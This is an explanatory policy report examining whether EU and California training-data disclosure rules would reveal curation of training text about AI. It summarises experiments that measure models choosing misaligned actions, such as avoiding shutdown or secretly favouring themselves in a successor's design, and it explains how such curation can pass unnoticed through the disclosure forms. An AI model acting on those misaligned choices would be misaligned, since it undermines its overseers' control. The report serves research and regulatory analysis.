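# Training-data transparency laws and whether they reveal how developers curate text about AI

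## What is portrayal curation, and what would reveal it?

Training-data transparency laws require AI developers to publish a description of the text, images and other material they train their models on. The European Union and California each have one. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Since August 2025, providers releasing a new model have had to publish a summary of its training content, using a form (the Template) that the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to the Act's recitals, the purpose is transparency, particularly for copyright holders and others who want to enforce their rights.

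California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation on their websites about the training data for generative AI systems and services that Californians can use. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, argued that it would help build consumers' confidence in AI.

Both texts date from 2024. Since then, researchers have begun to test whether training text about AI changes how the resulting model behaves, which neither text addresses. The web holds a great deal of such text, including writing about film villains, company announcements, and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive the people overseeing it. Portrayal curation means selecting, weighting or writing training text according to how it depicts AI systems, for example by removing some documents or repeating others. It uses the same tools as the rest of data preparation,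 so whether the published disclosures would reveal it to an outsider depends first on how developers assemble training data.

### From web crawl to training mix

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, over trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI on its open model of the same name, gives an unusually full account of where the model's training tokens come from.

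The institute started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. It used simple rules to discard spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion. The institute then used two classifiers (small models that sort text) to label every remaining page, one by topic, such as politics or science and technology, and the other by quality. With 24 topics and 20 quality grades, this produced 480 bins of web text.

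To weight the bins, the team next trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how each did on test questions, and used the results to calculate how much of each bin to include. Ordinary web pages fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, grew from 34.1 billion tokens to 152 billion, so the average page appeared more than four times. This is called upsampling, which means giving a kind of text a larger share of training than it had in the source, by repeating it or adding more of it.

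The Olmo team chose its topics and weights to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. But a developer who can count, grade and reweight pages about politics can do the same for pages about AI by adding one more classifier. Filtering for quality could also change how AI is portrayed unintentionally. The Olmo quality classifier's examples of good text were largely chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and a similar classifier could remove some of the science fiction or polemic about AI.

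Many developers also add model-written text to their training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, distinguishes between having a large model write documents from scratch and having a smaller one rephrase existing web pages in another format, such as questions and answers. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the company Arcee's models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The aim there was format, style and variety, but a developer could use the same prompt that turns a page into questions and answers to make the robot in it behave better.

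Developers train the model on all this text in stages. Pretraining uses a large general corpus, 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining uses a smaller selected mix, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, which includes the best of the earlier data and many worked problems. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples of good answers and with feedback, turning a text predictor into an assistant.

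Developers use the term "midtraining" without a standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat it as a distinct stage that refines data quality and extends the length of text a model can handle at once. So when a company's disclosure describes its "pretraining data", readers may not be able to tell whether that includes the midtraining mix.

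### Five ways to change the portrayal of AI

Within this process a developer has five operations at hand.

- Topic-based filtering removes text because it is about AI, whatever it says. A filter on the phrase "large language model" takes out press releases along with warnings.
- Stance-based filtering removes or keeps text about AI according to whether it shows AI favourably or unfavourably, or as well or badly behaved.
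- Upsampling, applied to this subject, gives chosen text about AI more weight, for example by running the same set of favourable essays through training five times.
- Synthetic documents are training texts written by an AI model, for instance invented news reports about a system that owns up to its mistakes.
- Rewriting keeps an existing text and alters the AI in it, or puts one in.

Topic-based filtering is a borderline case because it ignores how a text depicts AI, but it belongs in the list because of its effect. If most writing about AI systems is alarming, then removing everything on the subject removes mostly alarming text. A developer who knows this can get much of the result of a stance-based filter while truthfully denying that it runs one.

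### Four models that differed only in their text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these operations in a controlled experiment. The work comes mainly from Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for its 2026 meeting. The team compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. All four were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining, but the text about AI differed between them.

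The first model was trained on the ordinary corpus. For the second, the researchers filtered both the pretraining and midtraining data with a blocklist of words and phrases. Some terms were enough to remove a document on their own: fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI safety organisations, general terms such as "LLM", and the names of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Other terms, such as "robot" or "autonomous system", removed a document only if it also contained a negative word such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The list therefore combined a topic filter with a crude stance filter. It flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents, which the researchers replaced by sampling again from the remaining text.

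They accepted many false hits to miss as little as possible. One midtraining document the list caught was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, with a passing remark about war between humans and a rival species.

The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents. Several language models wrote about 15 million of these documents, totaling about 11 billion tokens, in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The documents show an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. It behaves badly in one set and well in the other, where the text also explains why it rejected the alternative. Each model was given one of the sets, which made up about 1% of its training tokens in both stages.

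Tice and colleagues measured the outcome with 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had drafted from writing on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current system. The "misaligned" option would typically help a system with aims of its own, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blogs and podcasts, and the synthetic documents were based on these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the questions the documents were based on. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

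| Text about AI in training | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is for models that were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the four rates are 35%, 31%, 27% and 13%.

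Removing nearly a tenth of the corpus lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, while adding 1% of favourable text lowered it by 36. The more effective change was also the smaller one, which makes portrayal curation harder to spot in a table of data sources.

In a further variant, the researchers used even less synthetic text by holding the favourable documents back until an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Half of those tokens were synthetic, which is less than a thousandth of all the training text, but they cut the misaligned share on the article questions from 45% to 1%. Unfavourable documents used in the same way raised it to 74%. Post-training narrowed the gap, and the rates without a system instruction ended at 15% and 46%. Doing this would be a trivial expense for a large company, since the team produced about a billion synthetic tokens for roughly 500 dollars.

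In the third row of the table, the model with added stories of bad behaviour was slightly worse than the untouched model before post-training but clearly better afterwards, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suspect that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to find and suppress in post-training. An outsider who tested only the finished models would have guessed wrong about the direction of the curation.

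In a side experiment, the team used public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the boy has a steadfast AI companion. These stories lowered misalignment far less than the synthetic documents did. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery. The synthetic documents may also have done better only because they resembled the test, which would weaken the main result.

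### How far the result reaches

That resemblance is the chief weakness of the design, and the textbook questions only partly reduce it because they are also two-option puzzles on the same themes. A choice between two written options also doesn't show what a system would do with real tools and a long task. The models were small and handled only English text, and the budget did not allow each training run to be repeated with a different random start. Post-training was simple by industry standards and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward and which the large laboratories now rely on heavily. Filtering removed most other knowledge of AI along with the frightening stories about it, so the filtered model's 31% could reflect either a better disposition or ignorance of the situations in the questions.

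Larger tests have since found weaker effects. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI trained models the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The pattern disappeared on tests closer to real use. In chat, the models trained on favourable and unfavourable documents mostly scored alike, and neither did worse than a model trained without either set. On tasks where the model acts on its own, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of alignment more prominent for the model.

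In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even at a cost. After further training on 8,192 examples where the charter and profit favoured the same crew, the model chose the charter's crew in 90% of cases where the two diverged. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that openly favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

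Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents about a model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

Taken together, the experiments make it likely that text about AI can influence a model's behavior where later training doesn't determine it, and unlikely that such text overrides later training that conflicts with it. How much it affects large commercial models is still unknown. A small or uncertain effect weakens the case for treating portrayal curation as a danger, but there is still reason to want disclosure, because nobody outside the companies can determine the size of the effect without knowing which models were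 trained on text curated in this way.

### Why an outsider would want to know

A developer may have good safety reasons to prefer some portrayals of AI, and Tice and colleagues recommend that developers add favourable ones. It also has commercial reasons. A company that sells AI gains if its model's answers about job losses are calm, or if the training text contains little about the company's own accidents and lawsuits. The two motives can lead to the same filter. The experiment's blocklist removed every document that named OpenAI or Anthropic. The scientific reason was sound, but the blocklist also removed any critical reporting on those firms in the corpus. If a company trained a model on the remaining text, the model might be safer, less informed about its maker, or both, and users could not tell which from its answers. Regulators testing a finished model face the same problem, as do researchers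 trying to learn whether good behaviour came from the data or from post-training. Both would learn more from the training text and the rule used to select it than from the model's answers.

### The five-fact test

To reveal portrayal curation, a disclosure has to let its reader establish five facts:

1. that selection happened, meaning that someone removed, reweighted, rewrote or added text;
2. that text about AI was its target;
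3. in which direction it went, towards favourable or unfavourable portrayals, or against the whole subject;
4. how much text it affected;
5. for which model, and at which stage of training.

The experiments show why the later items belong on the list. Half a billion tokens had different effects when spread across midtraining than when added in a final burst, so readers learn little from the amount unless they also know the training stage. A company may also apply this curation to one model in a family but not the others.

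Direction is the easiest item to leave out. Suppose a developer accurately reported that it had used a blocklist of AI-related terms to remove 9.3% of its pretraining documents. Readers would learn that the developer had filtered its data, what the filter targeted, how much it removed and at what stage. But they would not learn that the filter was far more likely to remove a text about robots if the text also contained the word "kills". They would need to see the list's categories or a plain statement of the rule to know that.

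A hypothetical disclosure such as "We filter our training data for quality and safety and supplement it with synthetic data" would establish only the first fact. It would be equally true of a developer who had deleted pornography and added algebra problems and of one who had deleted every unflattering story about AI.

A sentence that passes need not be much longer, as this invented example shows: "In midtraining Model A, we removed the 3% of documents that a classifier rated as showing AI systems as hostile or deceitful, and added 500 million tokens of synthetic stories in which AI systems accept correction." It does not identify any source, classifier or document.

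The test leaves out motive because a developer can state any motive it likes, and no reader could check it against the data. The test also doesn't check whether the disclosure is true, so a false one that covers all five facts would pass. Detecting the falsehood would require access to the data or the model.

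## What does the EU template make providers publish?

Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", which providers must base on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to Recital 107, which guides the reading of the law but creates no duties itself, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers might, for example, list their main datasets and describe their other sources in narrative form. The summary should also take due account of trade secrets.

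The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), after 34 numbered points of explanation. Providers must use it, including those that release their models as open source, who are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties.

The Commission left open the possibility of reviewing the form before August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers began, but it does not appear to have revised it. In August 2026, the Commission's French download page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still offered the July 2025 version. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries describes the same three-part form and mentions no revision.

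### Whom the summary should help

Points 8 to 12 of the Notice list the interests at stake. Copyright holders come first, because they need to know what a provider trained on to enforce their rights. The summary may also help people find out whether a provider used their personal data. Companies that build products on a model can judge how diverse its training data is and correct for gaps, which the European Commission links to non-discrimination and linguistic and cultural diversity. Researchers can study a model's limitations and the risks from its data. The last interest is competition, since the summary may show whether a provider trained its model on another model's output or on what its own customers typed.

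Most of these readers want to know whose text a provider used and where it came from, and the form's fields mostly serve them. A newspaper, for example, can check for its own articles without knowing whether the provider preferred the ones that praised AI. Researchers are the exception, because a model's limitations may depend on what the text depicts and why the provider kept it.

### Size and general description

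The provider first names itself and the model, then describes the training data as a whole in section 1.3. For text, the provider ticks one of three size boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It can also give an approximate size in another unit. Images, audio and video have their own size bands.

The middle band for text is so wide that Olmo 3 would share it with a model trained on a thousandth as much text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, half a billion tokens of favourable stories were enough to change a model's answers sharply. Adding that many tokens would move a provider into a different band only if its corpus were already close to the band's upper limit.

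Providers report the size of their training data after pre-processing, so the figure does not show what they removed. The instructions also leave open whether a document that appears five times in training counts once or five times. If it counts once, upsampling does not change the total.

The provider must then describe the types of content, for which the template suggests genres such as fiction, scientific text, press publications, social media comments and source code. Another field covers the languages in the data. A third is for "other relevant characteristics", and the template's examples are national, regional and demographic features. Providers need to fill in this third field only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable. A provider could use it to report that its text about AI was unusually favourable, but nothing in the instructions suggests doing so.

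### Public datasets

The second part of the form covers data sources by category. It defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection, and filtering such a collection does not create a new dataset that the provider must disclose separately. A company could therefore take Common Crawl, delete every page that mentions Skynet and report that it had used Common Crawl.

Section 2.1 covers datasets that third parties have compiled and that anyone can download for free, such as Common Crawl snapshots. Providers must name and link to the "large" ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data they used in the same modality (text, images and so on). They calculate this share after filtering, and they may not split a dataset to get below the threshold. They only need to give a general description of the remaining public datasets.

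A provider that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text does not have to name a collection smaller than 300 billion tokens, or 3% of the total. Much smaller collections can matter. The Olmo team upsampled FineMath, a mathematical collection, more than fourfold, and it still made up only about 2.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If the whole mix counted as public data, a provider would not have to name FineMath.

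Synthetic documents made up an even smaller share of the training text in each of Tice and colleagues' models, about 1%. If another developer published a collection of such stories and a provider used it in that proportion, the provider would report it under 2.1, where public synthetic datasets belong, but could leave out its name. Under the template, the general description of smaller datasets "could include" their nature, with synthetic data as one example, so the provider might not disclose that a machine wrote the stories.

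Section 2.1 requires a provider that trained on only part of a large public dataset to indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". This is the mandatory field that comes closest to portrayal curation, so any argument that the form already covers the practice has to rely on it.

### Private, crawled and user data

The template requires less detail about private data. A provider that has commercially licensed text from rightsholders must answer "yes" in section 2.2.1 and state the modality. The European Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the agreements because they signed them. But other readers can't see what was licensed, so a company could buy ten years of enthusiastic technology journalism and report only that it had licensed text.

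Section 2.2.2 covers other private datasets, such as those from data brokers. Providers list the main ones by name if the public already knows about them. Otherwise they give the modality, the languages and the "nature of the content". The template's examples of the latter are personal data, copyright-protected content and machine-generated data. Again, none of the examples describes what the text is about.

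Section 2.3 covers data that the provider crawled itself or had others crawl for it, and is the most demanding part of the form. The provider must name its crawlers and state their purposes, their behaviour (such as whether they respect paywalls) and the period of collection. It must give a "comprehensive description" of the type of content and of the websites, such as news sites, blogs, forums and government portals. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

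A publisher can search a domain list for its own site, and a researcher can see whether a provider relied on forums or on scientific journals. But the list contains no amounts, and an entry such as "example.com" does not distinguish the site's articles about AI from its other pages. The duty to list domains also does not cover web pages taken from a public collection such as Common Crawl, so a provider that got its web text there, as the Olmo team did, would not have to publish a list for that text.

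In section 2.4, the provider answers two yes-or-no questions about its use of user data, one covering conversations with its models and one covering its other products. It also describes the products and ticks the data's modality. These answers would stay the same if the provider kept only conversations in which users praised its assistant.

### Text that machines and people write to order

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had others create, to train the model on another model's output. The provider states whether it used such data and in which modality. It names the generating models that are on the market and links to their summaries. For other generating models, including its own unreleased ones, it provides information about the model and, where known and needed, a general description of its training data.

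The template has no field for the amount, subject or purpose of synthetic text. Point 21 of the Notice makes clear that the European Commission limited this information deliberately. The introduction to section 2.5 mentions model alignment as one use of synthetic data, but the provider does not have to state which use applies. Two developers would fill in the section identically if one had a model write algebra problems and the other had the same model write stories about obedient robots.

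The template is less clear about whether rewritten text counts as synthetic data. Its synthetic data section excludes the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", and its examples, depth maps and text descriptions of images, add to an existing item. A version of *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a robot companion is a new text that the model learns from directly, so it is better read as synthetic data. A provider could still argue that it had only enriched the novel.

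Text by human authors may require a fuller account. Section 2.6 covers data that the earlier categories leave out, including offline sources, datasets labelled by hired workers and human feedback for reinforcement learning. The provider must describe both the sources and the data in narrative form. A company that paid novelists to write about well-behaved AI would probably report their work here, and an honest description of the data would likely mention the subject. If the novelists kept their copyright and licensed the stories to the company, it could instead argue that the stories belong in section 2.2.1 and write "yes" and "text" there.

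### What the provider took out

The third part of the form covers data processing, starting with copyright in Section 3.1. EU law lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining, and providers must describe how they respect those opt-outs. Opt-outs can unintentionally change how the training data portrays AI, for instance if newspapers critical of AI opt out more often than company blogs, but providers only have to describe their procedure.

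Section 3.2 covers the removal only of content that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The instructions mention blacklists, keywords and classifiers, which a developer would also use to filter text by its stance on AI. But the measures covered "do not include data selection practices", such as those that increase a model's capability. An essay arguing that AI will ruin its owners is legal, so a provider that deletes it has nothing to report in this section.

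An earlier draft would have required providers to disclose more. In January 2025 the European AI Office presented its plans to a working group of interested parties in slides titled *Template for summary of training data* (2025). The slides included a section where providers would have described any content they considered "unwanted" in their training data and listed the measures they took to avoid or remove it. Because providers would have decided for themselves what was unwanted, the section would have covered legal text too. A provider that filtered out hostile writing about AI would have had to mention it or give an incomplete answer.

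Under the draft, providers would also have reported the overall size of each category of data, including synthetic data. The final template keeps only the three size bands for the whole corpus. But it is stricter about naming public datasets, since it lowered the threshold from 5% to 3%.

By then the AI Office had held a consultation. According to its slides, industry opposed having to disclose specific data treatment processes and the data's precise composition. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations asked for each work to be disclosed. For synthetic data, they wanted information about the model that generated it and about "data-cleaning standards".

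The Commission then took comments on the draft from 111 interested parties, but how it weighed them is unclear. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed 242 measures for grading completed summaries. They struggled to define an ideal answer, mainly because they did not know why the form, which the Commission had finalized in private, contained some fields and lacked other plausible ones.

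In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) also make six proposals for the next version of the template, including more structured questions, better guidance on what each field should contain, tests with the intended readers and a central website for all summaries. These changes would make the summaries easier to find and compare. None of the six would add a question about selecting data by subject or viewpoint.

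### Which model, and which stage?

A summary must give the versioned name of every model it covers, so readers can establish part of the fifth fact. Under point 13 of the Notice, the summary covers data from every training stage, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, so a provider cannot leave out its midtraining mix on the ground that it is not "pretraining data". But the provider reports all the stages together, so readers cannot establish which data was used at which stage. They can sometimes guess from references to alignment and reinforcement learning in sections 2.5 and 2.6.

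Several models may share a summary if their individual summaries would be identical. Tice and colleagues added favourable stories to one model's training data and unfavourable stories to another's. If a company had released both models, it could have given the same answers in every field and published one summary for the two.

A provider that trains a released model on more data must update the summary if the new data changes what the summary should contain. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A new batch of stories generated by a model that the summary already names would change none of the entries, so it would not require an update. The European Commission also treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, even when the provider markets them under new names.

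### The balance with trade secrets

The Commission deliberately left out how providers curate their data. The January slides call for "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Point 18 of the Notice describes a "careful balancing exercise" between disclosure and confidentiality. Providers must give specific details only where people need them to meaningfully exercise their rights under EU law, while the Commission protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Under point 22, providers do not have to disclose the exact mix and composition of their data sources.

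Point 18 protects the manner of curation, which includes filtering and rewriting, while point 22 covers the data mix, which upsampling changes. Section 2.5 covers the existence of synthetic documents, which is an ingredient, but their subject and quantity are part of the recipe.

Still, the protection has limits that a provider might overlook. The Notice refers to the *precise* manner of curation and the *exact* mix. A provider that wrote "we removed documents that portrayed AI systems as hostile" would reveal no classifier, keyword list or mixing ratio. The form's link to legal rights explains better than this protection why there is no field for such a general statement. A photographer can cite copyright and a forum user can cite data protection law, but a person who wants to know how a model's training text portrayed AI has no equally specific right to cite. The freedom of science, mentioned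 in point 11, is probably the nearest.

### The case for a broader duty

The summaries are useful to researchers even in their present form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, find "significant shortcomings in the template" but call it the best chance for now to see what goes into the leading models. A researcher could go further and argue that the existing rules already require providers to disclose any curation of text about AI.

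One could argue that a provider misleads readers if it removes documents hostile to AI from a large public dataset and describes this as "quality filtering". A provider that uses only part of such a dataset must indicate its general approach to selection, and a well-written warning about AI is not a low-quality document. Point 25 requires providers to report in good faith, accurately and comprehensively. Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the Notice describes the Template as a minimal baseline. Point 11 lists researchers among those who should benefit, and refers specifically to the risks and harms associated with the data.

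This reading is persuasive where the portrayal of AI was one of the main criteria for selecting text. A provider that kept only the tenth of a public news archive that was favourable to AI could not honestly describe its general approach without mentioning that. The trade-secret points would be a poor defence for omitting it, since describing a general approach reveals less than describing the precise manner of curation. Readers would then learn that the provider had filtered text about AI and whether it had favoured positive or negative portrayals.

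The argument that the template requires disclosure is much weaker for a narrow filter. Developers run dozens of filters on web text, and a fair account of their "general" approach may leave out one that removes a thousandth of a dataset. The field that asks for this account also covers only large public datasets. Section 2.3 has no equivalent field for crawled pages, although its "comprehensive description" of content gives researchers some information. The field also doesn't cover a provider that adds favourable documents, because adding documents is not selecting part of a dataset.

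The other supports for the broader reading are weaker than they first seem. Point 11 describes what transparency "may" make easier, but does not entitle researchers to any particular fact. The duty of good faith in point 25 applies to the information in the summary, so it forbids false or evasive answers but does not add a field. The European Commission also describes the Template as the "sole guidance" for these summaries, so a provider that honestly completed every mandatory field could reasonably believe it had complied. The broader reading therefore gives researchers a respectable argument about one field, but does not cover most of the five operations.

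### An invented example

An imaginary provider has a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of text. Of these, 9 trillion come from public datasets, 5 trillion come from its own crawl of 2 million domains, and 1 trillion are mathematics and code written by an unreleased in-house model.

The provider changes how the corpus portrays AI. It removes 15 billion tokens of text hostile to AI, 10 billion from the public datasets and 5 billion from the crawl. It then adds 150 billion tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AI, written by its unreleased model. The corpus now holds 15.135 trillion tokens. About 1% of them are new, roughly the share that Tice and colleagues used. The table shows what the provider could enter in the main fields before and after the change.

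| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of text (1.3) | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Types of content (1.3) | Fiction, news, scientific text, social media comments, source code | Same entry |
| Large public datasets (2.1) | Names, links and "we filter for quality, safety and duplicates" | Same names and links; same sentence unless the new filter counts as part of the general approach |
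| Crawled domains (2.3) | 200,000 names | Almost the same 200,000 names |
| Synthetic data (2.5) | Yes; text; information about the provider's own model | Same entry |
| Illegal content (3.2) | Blocklists and classifiers against child abuse and terrorist material | Same entry |

Sections 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 stay as they were too, because the provider has changed no private data, user data or human-made data.

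In section 2.1, the threshold for naming a dataset falls from 270 billion tokens to 269.7 billion. The list of names would change only if a dataset was very close to the threshold or lost an unusual share of its text. Only the sentence about filters is open to dispute. The provider would point out that the new filter removed about 0.1% of its public data, and the researcher would answer that hostility to AI has nothing to do with quality or safety.

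The domain list barely changes because the filter removes documents, while the list ranks whole sites. The provider removed 5 billion tokens, a thousandth of its crawl, from a large number of sites. If the cutoff for the top 10% of domains is 3 million tokens, a newspaper that supplied 400 million tokens and lost 2 million stays on the list, as does a forum about the dangers of AI that supplied 20 million and lost 12 million. A blog that falls from 4 million tokens to 2 million drops out, and another small site takes its place. The public would see only the list made after filtering, with no earlier version to compare it with.

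If the provider had blocked the forum's whole domain, the forum's name would be missing from the form. A reader who knew the forum was large might wonder why, but the form does not require the provider to explain an absence. The name could also be missing because the forum refused the crawler, put its pages behind a login or reserved its copyright.

This provider already used synthetic text, as many developers do, so its entry for synthetic data stays the same. A provider that had never used any would have to change "no" to "yes" and give information about the model that generated the text. Readers would learn that the provider had added machine-written text, which is the first of the five facts, but not whether that text was stories about AI or algebra exercises.

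Providers may choose to disclose how they curate text about AI. The form has nine optional boxes: one in section 1.3, one for each category of data except commercially licensed text, one on copyright reservations and one at the end for other information about data processing. The instructions give examples of what to add, including dataset sizes, extra domain names and the method of counting tokens. The last box is for matters relevant to rights under EU law, but the one in section 2.5 is for any relevant information about synthetic data. The summary is complete even if the provider leaves that box empty, but two sentences there would be enough to disclose the curation: "In midtraining this model, we added 150 billion tokens of synthetic text showing AI systems that behave well. We also removed 15 billion tokens of text hostile to AI from the pretraining data."

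## What does California's AB 2013 make developers publish?

AB 2013, which the AI company xAI is challenging in court, is much shorter than the European template. It adds two sections to California's Civil Code, one with definitions and one with a list of twelve items. It prescribes no form, so each developer decides how to arrange its documentation and how much to write. One item on the list, which has no counterpart in the template, requires developers to state why they altered their data.

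### Who must publish, and when

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation or state or local agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for members of the public. The duty applies only to generative AI, which produces text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. Small companies and open-source projects are not exempt.

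A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes how a system functions or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The law sets no numerical threshold, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The brief final round of training on favourable stories in Tice and colleagues' experiment would probably qualify, because it sharply changed the model's answers.

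The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, but an Assembly analysis of the final amendments, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), describes the duty as limited to the original developers, even if a third party trains the system further. The two may be consistent if developers only have to document data they used themselves, so that the original developer doesn't have to document a later company's additions. The later company still meets the definition, and a court would normally give the enacted words more weight than a staff summary. A firm that trained an open model further on flattering stories about AI would therefore probably have to publish documentation, but only for its own data.

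Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation for systems released since the start of 2022. They must also post it before making any later release or substantial modification publicly available to Californians, whether or not users pay. This is stricter than the European rule for models that a provider trains further, which generally allows six months between updates.

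The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or flying aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. It also does not apply to systems made only for a company's affiliates or a hospital's medical staff. None of these exceptions covers an ordinary public chatbot.

### Sources, rights and numbers

Eight of the twelve items together resemble an inventory of the datasets. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners (item 1). They must also state whether they bought or licensed the datasets (6) and whether the datasets contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent (5), personal information (7), or aggregate consumer information (8), which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone. The other three cover the number of data points (3), the period of collection (10) and the dates when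 the developer first used the datasets (11).

The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" and "datasets" to mean any item used in training. But the law does not define a data point, so one developer could count documents and another tokens. Developers may give the number of data points in "general ranges" of any width, and they don't have to say how much text they removed. They also don't have to publish a list of crawled domains like the European one. A company could delete every article critical of AI from its corpus without changing its answers to any of these eight items.

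The documentation may not separate training data from test data, because the law defines training to include testing and validating a system. If a developer listed stories about deceitful robots, readers might not know whether it had trained the model on them or only tested the model with them.

### What the data is for and how it is labelled

Item 2 requires developers to describe how their datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system. This could reveal text that a developer added. If a company had to explain what stories about obedient AI systems contributed to its assistant, it could hardly avoid mentioning how it wanted the assistant to behave. However, the law lets the company describe all its datasets together, so it could cover the stories with a general statement such as "the datasets teach the model about language and the world." Item 2 also covers only the data a developer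 used, so it doesn't require developers to describe what they filtered out.

Item 4 requires developers to describe the "types of data points" in their datasets. For labeled datasets, this means the types of labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or a rating of a chatbot's answer. For unlabeled datasets, it means the data's general characteristics, and "text and computer code in several languages" would probably be enough.

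The rule on labels could matter for portrayal curation because developers often sort web pages with classifiers. The Allen Institute, for example, labelled every page in its pool by topic and quality. If a company also graded pages by how favourably they depicted AI, and kept the grades in its dataset, item 4 would require it to mention that type of label. Readers would then know that the company had sorted text by its stance on AI, but not whether it had removed the hostile pages or repeated them. If the company deleted the grades after filtering, however, the dataset would have no such labels to describe.

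### Synthetic data, with the purpose optional

Item 12 requires developers to disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation". They "may" also explain why they needed it. A developer who had a model write stories about well-behaved AI can therefore give the same answer, "yes", as one who had a model write algebra problems.

The definition also leaves some doubt about which texts count. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Rephrasing a web page fits this well, since the page is the seed, but having a model write a story from a one-line instruction fits less well. Tice and colleagues based their documents on test questions, which one could call seeds, but a film script about an AI system resembles a two-option question more in theme than in statistical characteristics.

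In their analysis of the bill, *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described synthetic data as a substitute for real data that is scarce, sensitive or biased. They warned that it might imitate reality poorly, introduce biases, or degrade models that learn from their own output. They did not discuss writing documents to change how a model behaves.

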